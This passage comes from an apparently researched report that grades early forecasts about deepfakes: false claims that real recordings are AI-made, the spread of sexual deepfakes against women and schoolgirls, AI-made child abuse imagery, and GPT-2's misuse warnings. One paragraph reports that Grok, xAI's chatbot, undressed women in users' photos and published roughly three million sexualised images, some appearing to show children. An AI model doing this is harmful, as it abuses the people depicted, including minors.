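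| Hwang (2020): easier tools multiply crude deepfakes, while sophisticated groups become the greater danger | Partly borne out: the tools spread, but the greater danger has not appeared in elections | Not judgeable: "over time" | Not judgeable: no quantity | Not borne out: campaigns and their allies were the main users | Partly borne out: costs fell as expected, but detection mattered little once campaigns published openly |

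## Did fake recordings make people doubt real ones?

A deepfake can do harm even if it fools nobody, because once people know that software can imitate a real person, anyone who appears in a damaging recording can claim that software made it. People who hear this excuse often enough may stop trusting recordings altogether. Forecasters warned of both effects before 2022, but some guilty people could get away with the excuse even if most of the public kept believing most of what it sees.

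### Why fakes might discredit genuine recordings

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron used "liar's dividend" to mean the benefit of falsely claiming that a real recording is AI-generated. They also warned that teaching the public about the danger of deepfakes makes this excuse more useful, because it works best on people who know deepfakes exist.

The broader warning came from Aviv Ovadya, an engineer who was then chief technologist at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility. He had been predicting an "Infocalypse" since 2016. In February 2018, *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018) reported his projection for the next two decades, which included "reality apathy", in which people facing constant misinformation give up trying to work out what is true. In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Ovadya asked whether "no one believing anything" would hurt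 civilization more than "everyone believing lies". His forecast has a rough deadline of 2038 but no threshold for how many people must give up.

People learn most things from what others tell them, and the philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings help keep those accounts honest. Sometimes a recording exposes a particular lie, as the White House tapes exposed Richard Nixon's. More often, people are careful about what they claim because a recording might turn up. If Rini is right, weaker trust in recordings would also weaken testimony about events that nobody filmed.

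Don Fallis of Northeastern University told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that once deepfakes were cheap and easy to make, video would be "no more probative, than a drawing". The more often fakes appear, the less a video should change a viewer's beliefs. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a minister took a bribe, and that footage surfaces for half of the ministers who take bribes. If fake footage surfaces for one innocent minister in a thousand, seeing a video should raise the viewer's estimate to about 99% (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.0008)). If it surfaces for one innocent minister in twenty, the same video should raise the estimate only to about 71%.

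Viewers don't know what share of recordings are fake, so they have to guess. Someone who guesses one in twenty when the true share is one in a thousand will doubt good evidence. Distrust can therefore spread much faster than deepfakes do, and liars benefit from it whether or not the public's guess is accurate.

### Who has blamed AI

Politicians were already dismissing genuine evidence as fake before Chesney and Citron wrote. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) recounts several cases from 2017. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, called images of police violence in Catalonia "fake photos", the American mayor Jim Fouts said that recordings of his offensive remarks were "phony, engineered tapes", and Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, answered an Amnesty International report with "You can forge anything these days". Chesney and Citron's new claim was that deepfakes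 would make this tactic more effective.

In an early case, which did not involve a guilty person, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video at the start of 2019 after months of illness. An allegation that the video was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup that January.

Lawyers then began to argue that recordings in their cases might be fake. In 2022, the defence of Guy Reffitt, on trial for his part in the attack on the US Capitol, suggested that video of him might be a deepfake, but the jury convicted him. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers, defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash, would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine because, they said, famous people are targets for deepfakes. The judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the recordings. The committee that drafts the US federal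 rules of evidence has written a procedure for such disputes, but in 2025 it held the text in reserve, partly because courts had seen few such cases.

Donald Trump claimed in August 2024 that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-made, although thousands of people had been there. In September 2025 he said the same of a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window, after his press office had treated it as genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. *«Είναι AI»*, by the Greek journalist Βλαχάκης (2026), traced the habit of dismissing genuine videos from the Tesla case to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

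Some recent denials are harder to classify. On 21 October 2026, four days after serious riots in France, Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. He did not identify any, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). He was probably right that some were circulating, but nobody can check an accusation that names no image. The partisan site Liberty Nation's *Deepfake Defense* reported that John Waldron, a state representative in Oklahoma, denied making the racist remarks in a leaked recording and cited software that rated it 95% to 99% synthetic. He may well be telling the truth. Honest and dishonest people can make the same denial, so counting denials doesn't show how many people lied.

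### The WITNESS cases

The best running record of disputed recordings comes from WITNESS, a human rights organisation whose Deepfakes Rapid Response Force analyses suspicious clips for journalists and fact-checkers. WITNESS's director, Sam Gregory, says in its *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) that a third of the cases the Force receives involve the liar's dividend or "plausible deniability". The latter includes denying that an event happened and leaving others to prove it.

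The figure comes from a small group that receives only disputed material, so it doesn't show how often people reject genuine recordings in general. The journalism network GIJN reported that the group's pilot drew on about 40 experts to examine dozens of clips, so a third of its cases could be a few dozen a year. Two staff members, Wojciak and anlen (2025), wrote in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that false claims of AI were growing faster than AI manipulation itself, but they gave no counts.

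Gregory described three cases in Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?*. A recording of a politician calling a voter gullible proved to be real, as did recordings that another politician had dismissed as AI. In the third case, a walkie-talkie recording seemed to capture a military leader ordering the bombing of civilians, and experts could not tell whether it was genuine. When nobody can prove that a recording is real, the person accused can deny it without proving that it is fake.

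WITNESS has also found that doubt can arise without anyone lying. Someone makes an AI meme of a protest, others share it as a real photograph, and people who spot the fake conclude that the protest never took place. Someone else sharpens a genuine picture with AI, and a detector then flags it. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video used as evidence in a case against protesters because an editor had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle. Gregory puts the accuracy of detectors at 85% to 90% in the best conditions. If one clip in ten is fake and a detector correctly identifies 90% of the fake clips and 90% of the genuine ones, half of the clips it flags will be genuine. Chesney and Citron wrote about people who exploit doubt on purpose, and largely failed to predict these honest mistakes.

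### Does the excuse work?

Vaccari and Chadwick ran the first experiment on deepfakes and doubt, with 2,005 British participants. They used BuzzFeed's fake video of Obama, in which he appears to call Trump an insulting name. One group saw a four-second clip, another saw 26 seconds, and a third saw the whole video, including the part that reveals it is fake. The researchers then asked all three groups whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

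Only 16% said yes, and the deceptive cuts fooled no more people than the full video did. But more people answered "I don't know" after a deceptive cut (35.1% for the short one and 36.9% for the longer one) than after the full video (27.5%). The unsure participants also reported less trust in news on social media. Through this added uncertainty, a deceptive cut lowered trust by only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale, and it had no other measurable effect on trust. The researchers assigned the videos at random but could not assign uncertainty at random, so the link between uncertainty and lower trust is only a correlation.

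Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real embarrassing statement by one of four politicians who had left office. Some then saw a made-up response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation or, for video, as a deepfake. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

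For written reports, both versions of the denial raised support for the politician, the first by 0.17 standard deviations across the studies and the second by 0.21. In the first study, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed to the politician. For video, three of the four tests found no significant effect. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

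Schiff and colleagues found a liar's dividend mostly for written stories, where deepfakes were irrelevant because people can invent such stories without AI. One of the five studies also compared the misinformation claim with a plain denial. The claim did better by 0.06 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps liars have always benefited about this much from denying a story. Or perhaps public worry about fakes now makes plain denials more believable too, which the experiment could not test.

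Their results on video may be out of date. The last of these experiments ran in the month ChatGPT came out, and by then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) repeated the test in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany. Each participant watched one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, then read a statement in which the politician either falsely called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

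The gap is large, but an apology for being drunk at work is a confession, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Participants who read the deepfake claim were more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the politicians' advantage. Most of the benefit probably came from not admitting anything. The participants were also mostly students who did not know the politicians, so they had little other information to judge them by.

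People who know the politician may be much harder to persuade. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him, which investigators found to be authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classified 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X. The writer distrusted him in 91.4% of them and believed him in 1.9%. Many cited his reputation, and others pointed to inside jokes and overlapping voices that they thought AI could not imitate. The second argument was reasonable in 2023 but gets weaker as the software improves. The replies come from people who chose to comment on a controversial man, so they don't represent Sudanese opinion.

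### Was trust falling anyway?

Americans' trust in the mass media had fallen sharply before deepfakes appeared. Gallup found that 72% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount in 1976, but only 32% did in 2016, a year before the first deepfakes appeared on Reddit. Trust recovered to 45% in 2018, then fell to 28% in 2025, when 8% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats trusted the media. Years of political attacks on the press explain that partisan gap better than fake recordings do. The Reuters Institute's surveys in several dozen countries show a smaller decline, from 44% who trusted most news in 2018 to 40% in 2025.

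These surveys measure trust in news organisations, not in recordings. Apparently nobody has asked the same question about video every year since before 2017, so a loss of trust in recordings could be hidden in the general decline. The experiments offer little evidence of such a loss. Schiff and colleagues found that a politician's false claim did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found no direct effect either. But a single exposure can't show what years of exposure would do, and only 23% to 33% of people in the American comparison groups trusted the media to begin with.

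Warnings about deepfakes may also have caused some of the doubt. In 2019, when deepfakes in politics were still rare, 90% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that altered videos and images cause confusion. Two American experiments published in 2022 found that warning people about deepfakes did not make them better at spotting fakes but did make them more likely to reject real political videos. Press coverage also exaggerated the research. In May 2020 the Washington Post published Vaccari and Chadwick's summary of the British experiment under the headline *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. The study had measured only trust in news on social media. In *New article*, Chadwick (2020) told readers to ignore the headline, which the newspaper's editors had changed without asking.

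Better teaching seems to avoid this side effect. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five kinds of short training on 1,200 Americans. The training made people up to 13 percentage points better at telling deepfake images from real ones, without lowering their trust in the real ones. It can teach people which images to doubt, which a general warning that fakes are everywhere does not.

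Alarm about fakes explains doubt about real recordings better in the early years than in 2026. Gregory said in March 2026 that AI-generated content had grown within a year from a small share of what fact-checkers handle to potentially a majority in the Middle East's current conflicts. People now often have good reason to doubt a war video, even if doubting a recording of a campaign speech in 2019 would have been a mistake.

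### Grades for denial and for collapse

Chesney and Citron were right that guilty people would blame deepfakes. Whether the excuse protects them is less clear. It failed in the court cases and with Ardol's commenters, while experiments with video had conflicting results. Ovadya's forecast runs until 2038, but the evidence so far does not show the public giving up on the truth. Fallis's prediction depended on deepfakes becoming cheap and easy to make. They now are, but courts still treat video as much stronger evidence than a drawing.

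| Forecast | Did it happen? | When | Scale | By and against whom | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesney and Citron (2018): guilty people dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes | Borne out | Not judgeable: no date | Not judgeable: no quantity | Borne out: politicians and parties to lawsuits | Partly borne out: detectors and honest edits also raise false doubts |
| Chesney and Citron (2018): the excuse helps them escape blame | Partly borne out: it works in some experiments | Not judgeable: no date | Not judgeable: no quantity | Partly borne out: little-known politicians gained in an experiment, Ardol did not | Partly borne out: a plain denial may work as well |
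| Ovadya (2018): people give up on telling true from false | Not borne out so far | Not judgeable before 2038 | Not judgeable: no threshold | Not judgeable | Not judgeable: other causes of distrust came first |
| Fallis (2019): cheap deepfakes leave video with no more weight than a drawing | Not borne out | Not judgeable: no date | Not borne out | Not judgeable: no culprit named | Partly borne out: fakes became cheap, but video kept much of its weight |

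## Who foresaw the spread of sexual deepfakes?

Sexual deepfakes were easier to foresee than political ones because pornography was the technology's first public use. By early 2018 people were already faking nude images of women, but it was still unclear how cheap the fakes would become, whether they would target women who were not famous, and whether children would be among the victims.

### What people could see by 2020

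Within about a month of Samantha Cole's December 2017 report on the Reddit face-swaps, Motherboard reported that people were now making fake pornography of women they knew. According to Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018), they collected photographs from the women's social media accounts and used web apps to find a porn performer with a similar face. Stylist's *We should all celebrate the deletion of ‘Deepfake’ celebrity porn videos* listed friends, classmates and ex-partners among the targets, and Vice mentioned Reddit users who shared fakes of their "high school girlfriends".

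A custom video still took some work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019), reprinted from the Washington Post, described the case of a woman in her forties. A stranger supplied a deepfake forum with 491 photographs of her, many from Facebook, and offered to pay for a video. Hobbyists delivered it in two days, at a time when the going rate was about $20.

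DeepNude, an app that went online on 23 June 2019, could turn a single photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. It did not work on men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. Cole wrote about it four days later, and the rush of downloads took the site offline within a day. The makers withdrew the app, saying "the world is not ready for DeepNude", and sold it to an anonymous buyer in July for $30,000. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, found that copies were still circulating and that two new services were selling a supposedly improved version for as little as $1 a picture.

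Ajder and his co-authors worked for Deeptrace, a deepfake detection company in Amsterdam, and the main part of their report was a count of deepfake videos online in June and July 2019. They searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake", looked for specialist sites through Google and forum links, and counted the videos on known deepfake YouTube channels. They found 14,678 videos, up from 7,964 the previous December. Nine specialist sites held 13,254 of them and mainstream pornography sites held 802, which together make up the report's well-known figure of 96%. Every person in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman, and 99% were actresses or musicians.

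That last figure is the weakest in the census. The researchers identified the women by looking up names from the video titles in Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers well-known people. A private woman would probably have no entry. The census is good evidence that most public deepfake videos were pornographic, but it can't reliably show whether most victims were famous.

A year later the same company, now called Sensity, found many victims who were private individuals. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020), in *Automating Image Abuse*, described a Telegram bot that "stripped" photographs for free and worked on a phone. It probably ran on DeepNude's code. By the end of July 2020 its users had posted 104,852 of the altered pictures in public channels. In a poll of users, 70% said they targeted private individuals and 16% said celebrities. The summary gives 104,852 as the number of women,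 but the researchers counted pictures, so a woman who appears in five is counted five times. The count also leaves out pictures that users kept to themselves.

The bot went live on 11 July 2019, two weeks after DeepNude's makers withdrew the software. In September the Deeptrace researchers forecast that the software would "likely continue to spread and mutate like a virus". They were right, and the bot that is the main evidence for this had already been running for two months without their knowing it.

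### What the campaigners forecast

The people who worked with victims made short forecasts, and almost none included a date or a number. Adam Dodge, who was training Californian detectives to recognise deepfakes in domestic abuse, told the Post in 2018: "With the ability to manufacture pornography, everybody is a potential target." Scarlett Johansson, whose face strangers had put into dozens of sex scenes, said "it's just a matter of time before any one person is targeted".

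Mary Anne Franks is a law professor who led the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that campaigns against the sharing of intimate images without consent. She said that for "the worst misogynist in the world", "this technology would allow you to accomplish whatever you wanted". This is a claim about what the tools permit, so it can't be graded as a forecast. Her article with Ari Waldman comes closer to a claim about consequences, but it describes something already under way. Franks and Waldman (2019) argued that unlimited free speech online had led to "silencing and self-censorship" among women and minorities.

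In written testimony for the House hearing of June 2019, Danielle Citron called deepfake sex videos "likely to have a disproportionate impact on women and marginalized communities" (Citron, *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, 2019). She told the committee that the abuse was "going to be increasingly felt by women and minorities" (House Intelligence Committee, transcript of *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, 2019).

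Strangers took ordinary photographs of Noelle Martin, an Australian campaigner, from social media, including some from when she was 17, and pasted her into pornography. In TNW's *Deepfakes are being weaponized to silence women* (2018), she called for stronger laws and said that governments, police and websites must cooperate "if this is ever going to be dealt with effectively". Her demand implies a forecast that the abuse would continue without such cooperation. TNW dates the first "deepfake" of her to about 2012, five years before the Reddit videos, so the early ones must have been ordinary edits made before deepfake software existed.

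Ajder and his co-authors made the most gradable statement. They expected the market for deepfake pornography to keep growing "unless decisive action is taken".

### From celebrities to classmates

Sexual deepfakes did keep spreading, although no single series tracks their growth. UN Women's *AI-powered online abuse* puts the number of deepfake videos online in 2023 at 550% above 2019. If the baseline is Deeptrace's count, that means about 95,000 videos. Tech Policy Press reported that the analyst Genevieve Oh counted more than 415,000 pornographic deepfake images uploaded to the ten leading sites in 2023. The two figures can't be combined into a trend because Oh counted still images, not videos.

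Apps and bots that undress people in photographs, usually called "nudify" tools, followed DeepNude. By October 2024, Telegram bots of this kind had millions of users, and there were documented cases of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), according to the OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024). Ajder and his Sensity colleagues had described that scenario step by step in 2020, from a photograph copied off social media to a demand for money within 24 hours, though they said it was unclear how often it was happening. The bot's administrator dismissed the risk at the time, telling the BBC in *Fake naked photos of thousands of women shared online*, "No one will blackmail anyone with this, since the quality is unrealistic." In 2023 the FBI warned the public about this kind of blackmail, as the Annenberg School for Communication's *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why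 Is It Thriving* reported.

Sexual deepfakes continued to target famous women, including female Twitch streamers in early 2023 and Taylor Swift in January 2024. One post of faked Swift images on X drew about 45 million views before the company removed it. Two former legal fellows of Franks's organisation wrote in Tech Policy Press that the images were a backlash against Swift's appearances at American football games. The two had seen the same kind of abuse harm women who were not famous years earlier.

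In September 2023, more than twenty schoolgirls aged 11 to 17 in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, discovered that boys they knew had run their photographs through a nudify app. A high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had a similar case the next month. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram users sorted their fakes into groups by school, and police said that about four in five of the suspects they caught for deepfake sex crimes that year were teenagers.

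Surveys give a better idea of how common sexual deepfakes are than a list of scandals does. The Center for Democracy & Technology found in 2024 that 15% of American high-school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Many students can know of the same deepfake, so that figure measures how widely cases are known rather than how many victims there are. Thorn, a child-protection group, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said someone had done this to them. These small percentages represent many people, and victims who never learn of the fakes can't report them.

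The abuse became more public around the turn of 2026, when users of X asked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that others had posted, and Grok published the results as replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group's definition includes people in swimwear or underwear, so the total is not a count of nudes or of crimes. But even a tenth of it would exceed all the images Sensity could find from the 2020 Telegram bot.

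Hardly anyone expected a large company to supply sexual deepfakes. Deeptrace's researchers pictured forums, anonymous coders and small paid services. Hany Farid came closest to foreseeing this. In the Post's 2018 article, he compared Silicon Valley's release of such tools to a reckless biologist releasing a virus to see what happens, and he wanted Google and other tech giants to slow down. He was talking about software libraries, but his criticism fits Grok fairly well.

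### Who thought of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and gets it removed, began monitoring AI-made material in early 2023. Its analysts saw the first examples that spring, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024.

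Within that modest rise, videos went from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to about 4,500. Offenders apparently took up video as soon as the tools could make it. The analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

The newest figure covers only still images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The comparison is correct, but 2025 was a low year. The rate for the first half of 2026 is nearly twice that of 2024, which is still an alarming increase.

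These numbers cover only what analysts found, which depends on where they looked and what the public sent in, so they don't measure how much of this material exists or how many people make it. In 2025 the IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery, up from 193, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* records 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds that year, so about one in 635 contained such imagery.

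Children also report suspected fakes themselves through Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline to let under-18s ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), relaying the Guardian, gives 420 reports so far in 2026 from children who thought the picture had been faked or altered, against 397 in all of 2025. The service received 1,894 submissions in 2025, according to CEOP Education's *IWF Annual Report 2025*, so about a fifth of the children who used it that year suspected a fake, a far higher share than in the IWF's general caseload. These children are a small, self-selected group, but they are the ones whose pictures circulate among people they know.

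Forecasts made before 2022 mostly mentioned the danger to children in passing. In the Post's article, Johansson worried that it might be too late for "women and children" to protect themselves. A deepfake maker who called himself Cerciusx said in the same article that he turned down personal requests because a fake could spread across a school campus and scar someone's life. He understood the school problem in 2018 better than most of the professionals did. The "high school girlfriends" Vice mentioned may have been adults by then. Citron reminded the committee in writing that Martin had been a high-school student, but the groups she named in her forecast were women and marginalised communities. The 2019 Deeptrace report does not cover children or schools.

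The Sensity researchers came closest. In the Telegram channels in 2020, they saw pictures of girls who appeared to be under age. They concluded that some users wanted the bot mainly to make such pictures, and passed the material to the police. This was an observation rather than a forecast, but it came more than two years before the IWF's monitoring began. It also contradicted what people who ran such services said. The bot's administrator said his team blocked anyone who uploaded pictures of minors, and the owner of a deepfake site had assured the Post that all targets must be 18 or older.

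The warnings may have overlooked sexual material involving minors partly because campaigners concentrated on a gap in the law that concerned adults. A writer in Vogue Singapore said of sexual material involving minors that "we have the necessary laws in place". That was broadly true in Britain, but a law against an image does little to stop thousands of people from making it at home. The other reason is that the forecasters were thinking of face-swaps and DeepNude, which both start from an existing photograph or video. None of the warnings had considered a model like Stable Diffusion, which the start-up Stability AI released in August 2022. It draws pictures from written descriptions, and anyone could download and modify it.

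Forecasters still missed the spread of sexual deepfakes after the model was out. The Atlantic's *We Haven’t Seen the Worst of Fake News*, published in December 2022, discussed text-to-image software at length but warned of faked abortion footage, faked political speeches and wartime forgeries. IWF analysts found the first AI-made abuse images a few months later.

### Grades for the sexual deepfake forecasts

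Nearly all the forecasters correctly predicted that the abuse would grow. They were less accurate about who would be involved. They expected women to be victims and strangers or former partners to be offenders, but rarely foresaw that girls would be targeted or that schoolboys would be responsible.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | When | Scale | By and against whom | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
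| Dodge (2018): anybody can become a target | Borne out | Not judgeable: no date | Not judgeable: no quantity | Partly borne out: private people, but overwhelmingly women and girls | Borne out |
| Citron (2019): women and minorities suffer most | Borne out for women | Not judgeable: no date | Not judgeable: no quantity | Partly borne out: little data on minorities | Borne out |
| Ajder and colleagues (2019): deepfake pornography keeps growing | Borne out | Not judgeable: no date | Not judgeable: no quantity | Partly borne out: women, but far beyond celebrities | Partly borne out: faked photographs as well as videos |
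| Ajder and colleagues (2019): DeepNude's software spreads and changes | Borne out | Borne out: already under way | Not judgeable: no quantity | Borne out | Borne out at first; later tools used newer models |
| Ajder and colleagues (2020): faked nudes serve for blackmail and public shaming | Borne out | Not judgeable: no date | Not judgeable: no quantity | Borne out: private people, including minors | Borne out |

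The clearest evidence for Citron's forecast comes from IWF data. Girls appear in 97% of the illegal AI-made images that the charity assessed in 2025 but in 77% of the imagery made without AI. AI seems to have concentrated the abuse on girls more than before.

### Did elections crowd the subject out?

In October 2019, Henry Ajder told Tech Times that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" and that "a lot of people are forgetting" the women already being harmed. Cole had argued in Vice in June 2018 that people should not forget that deepfakes began as a way to own women's bodies. An easy, rough test of the complaint is to measure how much space particular documents gave to politics, fraud and sexual deepfakes.

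Ajder's report has three pages on pornography, four on politics and two on cybercrime, although pornography made up 96% of the videos. That imbalance is mild, but the House hearing was much more lopsided. The scenarios in Adam Schiff's opening statement were all about politics and propaganda, and Citron was the only one of the four witnesses to describe sex videos in an opening statement. According to Vogue Singapore, the British government's white paper on online harms listed uploads from prison as a major harm but not abuse of women.

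Citron's written testimony covers deepfake sex videos under only one of its five headings on threats, but it devotes about 400 words to them there, compared with about 80 in the paragraph on tipping an election. Counting headings would understate the attention it gives them.

The press gave sexual deepfakes very little attention. A long Washington Post article from the week of the hearing, reprinted by Valley News, mentions pornography in half a clause. *Deepfakes Wreak Havoc*, a short 2019 piece from DeepLearning.AI, devotes one sentence to the harassment of women and the rest to public trust. Committees and editors largely neglected the subject, though specialists on abuse did not.

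Their reasons were partly institutional. An intelligence committee deals with foreign states, and much of the money for detection research came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Post's reporters also noted that lawmakers feared for their own reputations. A politician can easily imagine being the victim of a fake bribery video. Experts also had less reason to include deepfake pornography in threat assessments, which focus on future dangers, because it already existed. IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* called the pornographic videos a scourge, then reassured readers that deepfakes "have not spread beyond these boundaries". Harms that affect one person at a time also rank low when experts compare dangers by total damage, as a London panel did in 2019.

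Sexual and political deepfakes overlapped more than these documents suggested. In April 2018 a fake sex video of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who investigates corruption and the persecution of minorities, spread across social media, along with her home address and threats of rape. She went offline for months, and few deepfakes before 2020 did as much to silence a political critic.

Even sympathetic writers tended to justify attention to the abuse of women by pointing to the harm others might face. Schick wrote in *How You Can End Up in a Porn Without Even Knowing It* (2020) that what looked like a "tawdry women's issue" was "a harbinger" of a much broader civil rights problem. Other harms did follow, but sexual abuse also grew, and its newest victims were mostly younger girls.

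## Did text generators bring the predicted flood of propaganda?

People were already making deepfake pornography of women when campaigners began to warn about it, but those who warned about machine-written propaganda in 2019 had no comparable abuse to point to. They had a program that wrote plausible paragraphs, and they remembered the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company whose hundreds of employees had posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 election. They reasoned that a propagandist with such a program could do the agency's work with far fewer people.

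Volume, reach and persuasion need separate grades, because software might produce more propaganda without more people seeing it, and more people might see it without changing their minds.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), on 8 million web pages. On subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts. When someone typed "Russia has declared war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally", GPT-2 wrote the rest of the news story, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish*.

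OpenAI's staff wrote that they could "imagine" four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake social media posts, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). They gave no date, likelihood or quantity for any of them.

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps, releasing a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. The delay gave it time to look for misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible offenders by skill, from curious amateurs to programmers who might build a spam tool to state-backed groups. They monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. People there talked about misusing GPT-2, but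 few of them understood machine learning, and nobody was clearly sharing malicious code. The talk had faded by mid-May. The researchers attributed the talk to press coverage of GPT-2, so OpenAI's own warning had probably caused much of the interest.

When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding covered only the places OpenAI could see, over nine months in which the best version was mostly unavailable. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that state-backed groups were hard to monitor, and knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

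Their most accurate forecast, which got little attention, was about a simple public interface for generating text at scale. They thought someone had a reason to build one because getting consistent, convincing text out of GPT-2 still took a lot of supervision. Such an interface would let unskilled people do harm, as FakeApp had with face-swapping. They called this a substantial threat and said they could not predict when it would come, and ChatGPT came out three years later.

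### Clark's verdict five years later

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, returned to the episode in an essay that Willison (2024) recommended in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark concluded that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. The harm also seemed smaller than he had expected. He thinks people in AI policy have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms.

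His explanation is that OpenAI's staff had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Very few organisations had comparable skills, so most misuse came only once there were tools that anyone could use. He also regrets naming misuses that nobody had tested. OpenAI had run an experiment on fake news articles but not on impersonation.

Clark suspects that holding GPT-2 back encouraged others to build their own versions and prove OpenAI wrong. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model. He also thinks restricting it for longer would have achieved little, because the cost of training such a model fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 in 2024.

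Clark says that the most disruptive use of language models has probably been low-grade content made for money, and that OpenAI did not foresee it. He is slightly too hard on himself, because Solaiman and colleagues did list people who would build tools for web spam, and named money as a possible motive. They anticipated this kind of content but not its scale.

### What researchers expected in 2020 and 2021

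OpenAI gave Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University early access to GPT-2, and they tested whether readers believed its text. In one group, 72% found its continuations of a New York Times article credible, against 83% for the real articles. A person had picked the best samples for that test. In a later test, a script discarded only text with obvious flaws. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, and the full model, more than four times the size, scored 6.91. Kreps and McCain wrote in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that many readers noticed errors of grammar or fact but explained them away and concluded that the story was authentic.

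Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, ran three experiments and found that readers largely could not tell machine-written news from human-written news, but that reading it barely changed their views on foreign policy. The Brookings article gave two reasons to worry anyway: the Internet Research Agency had wanted to harden opinions more than to change them, and a propagandist can also put out so much noise that citizens stop listening.

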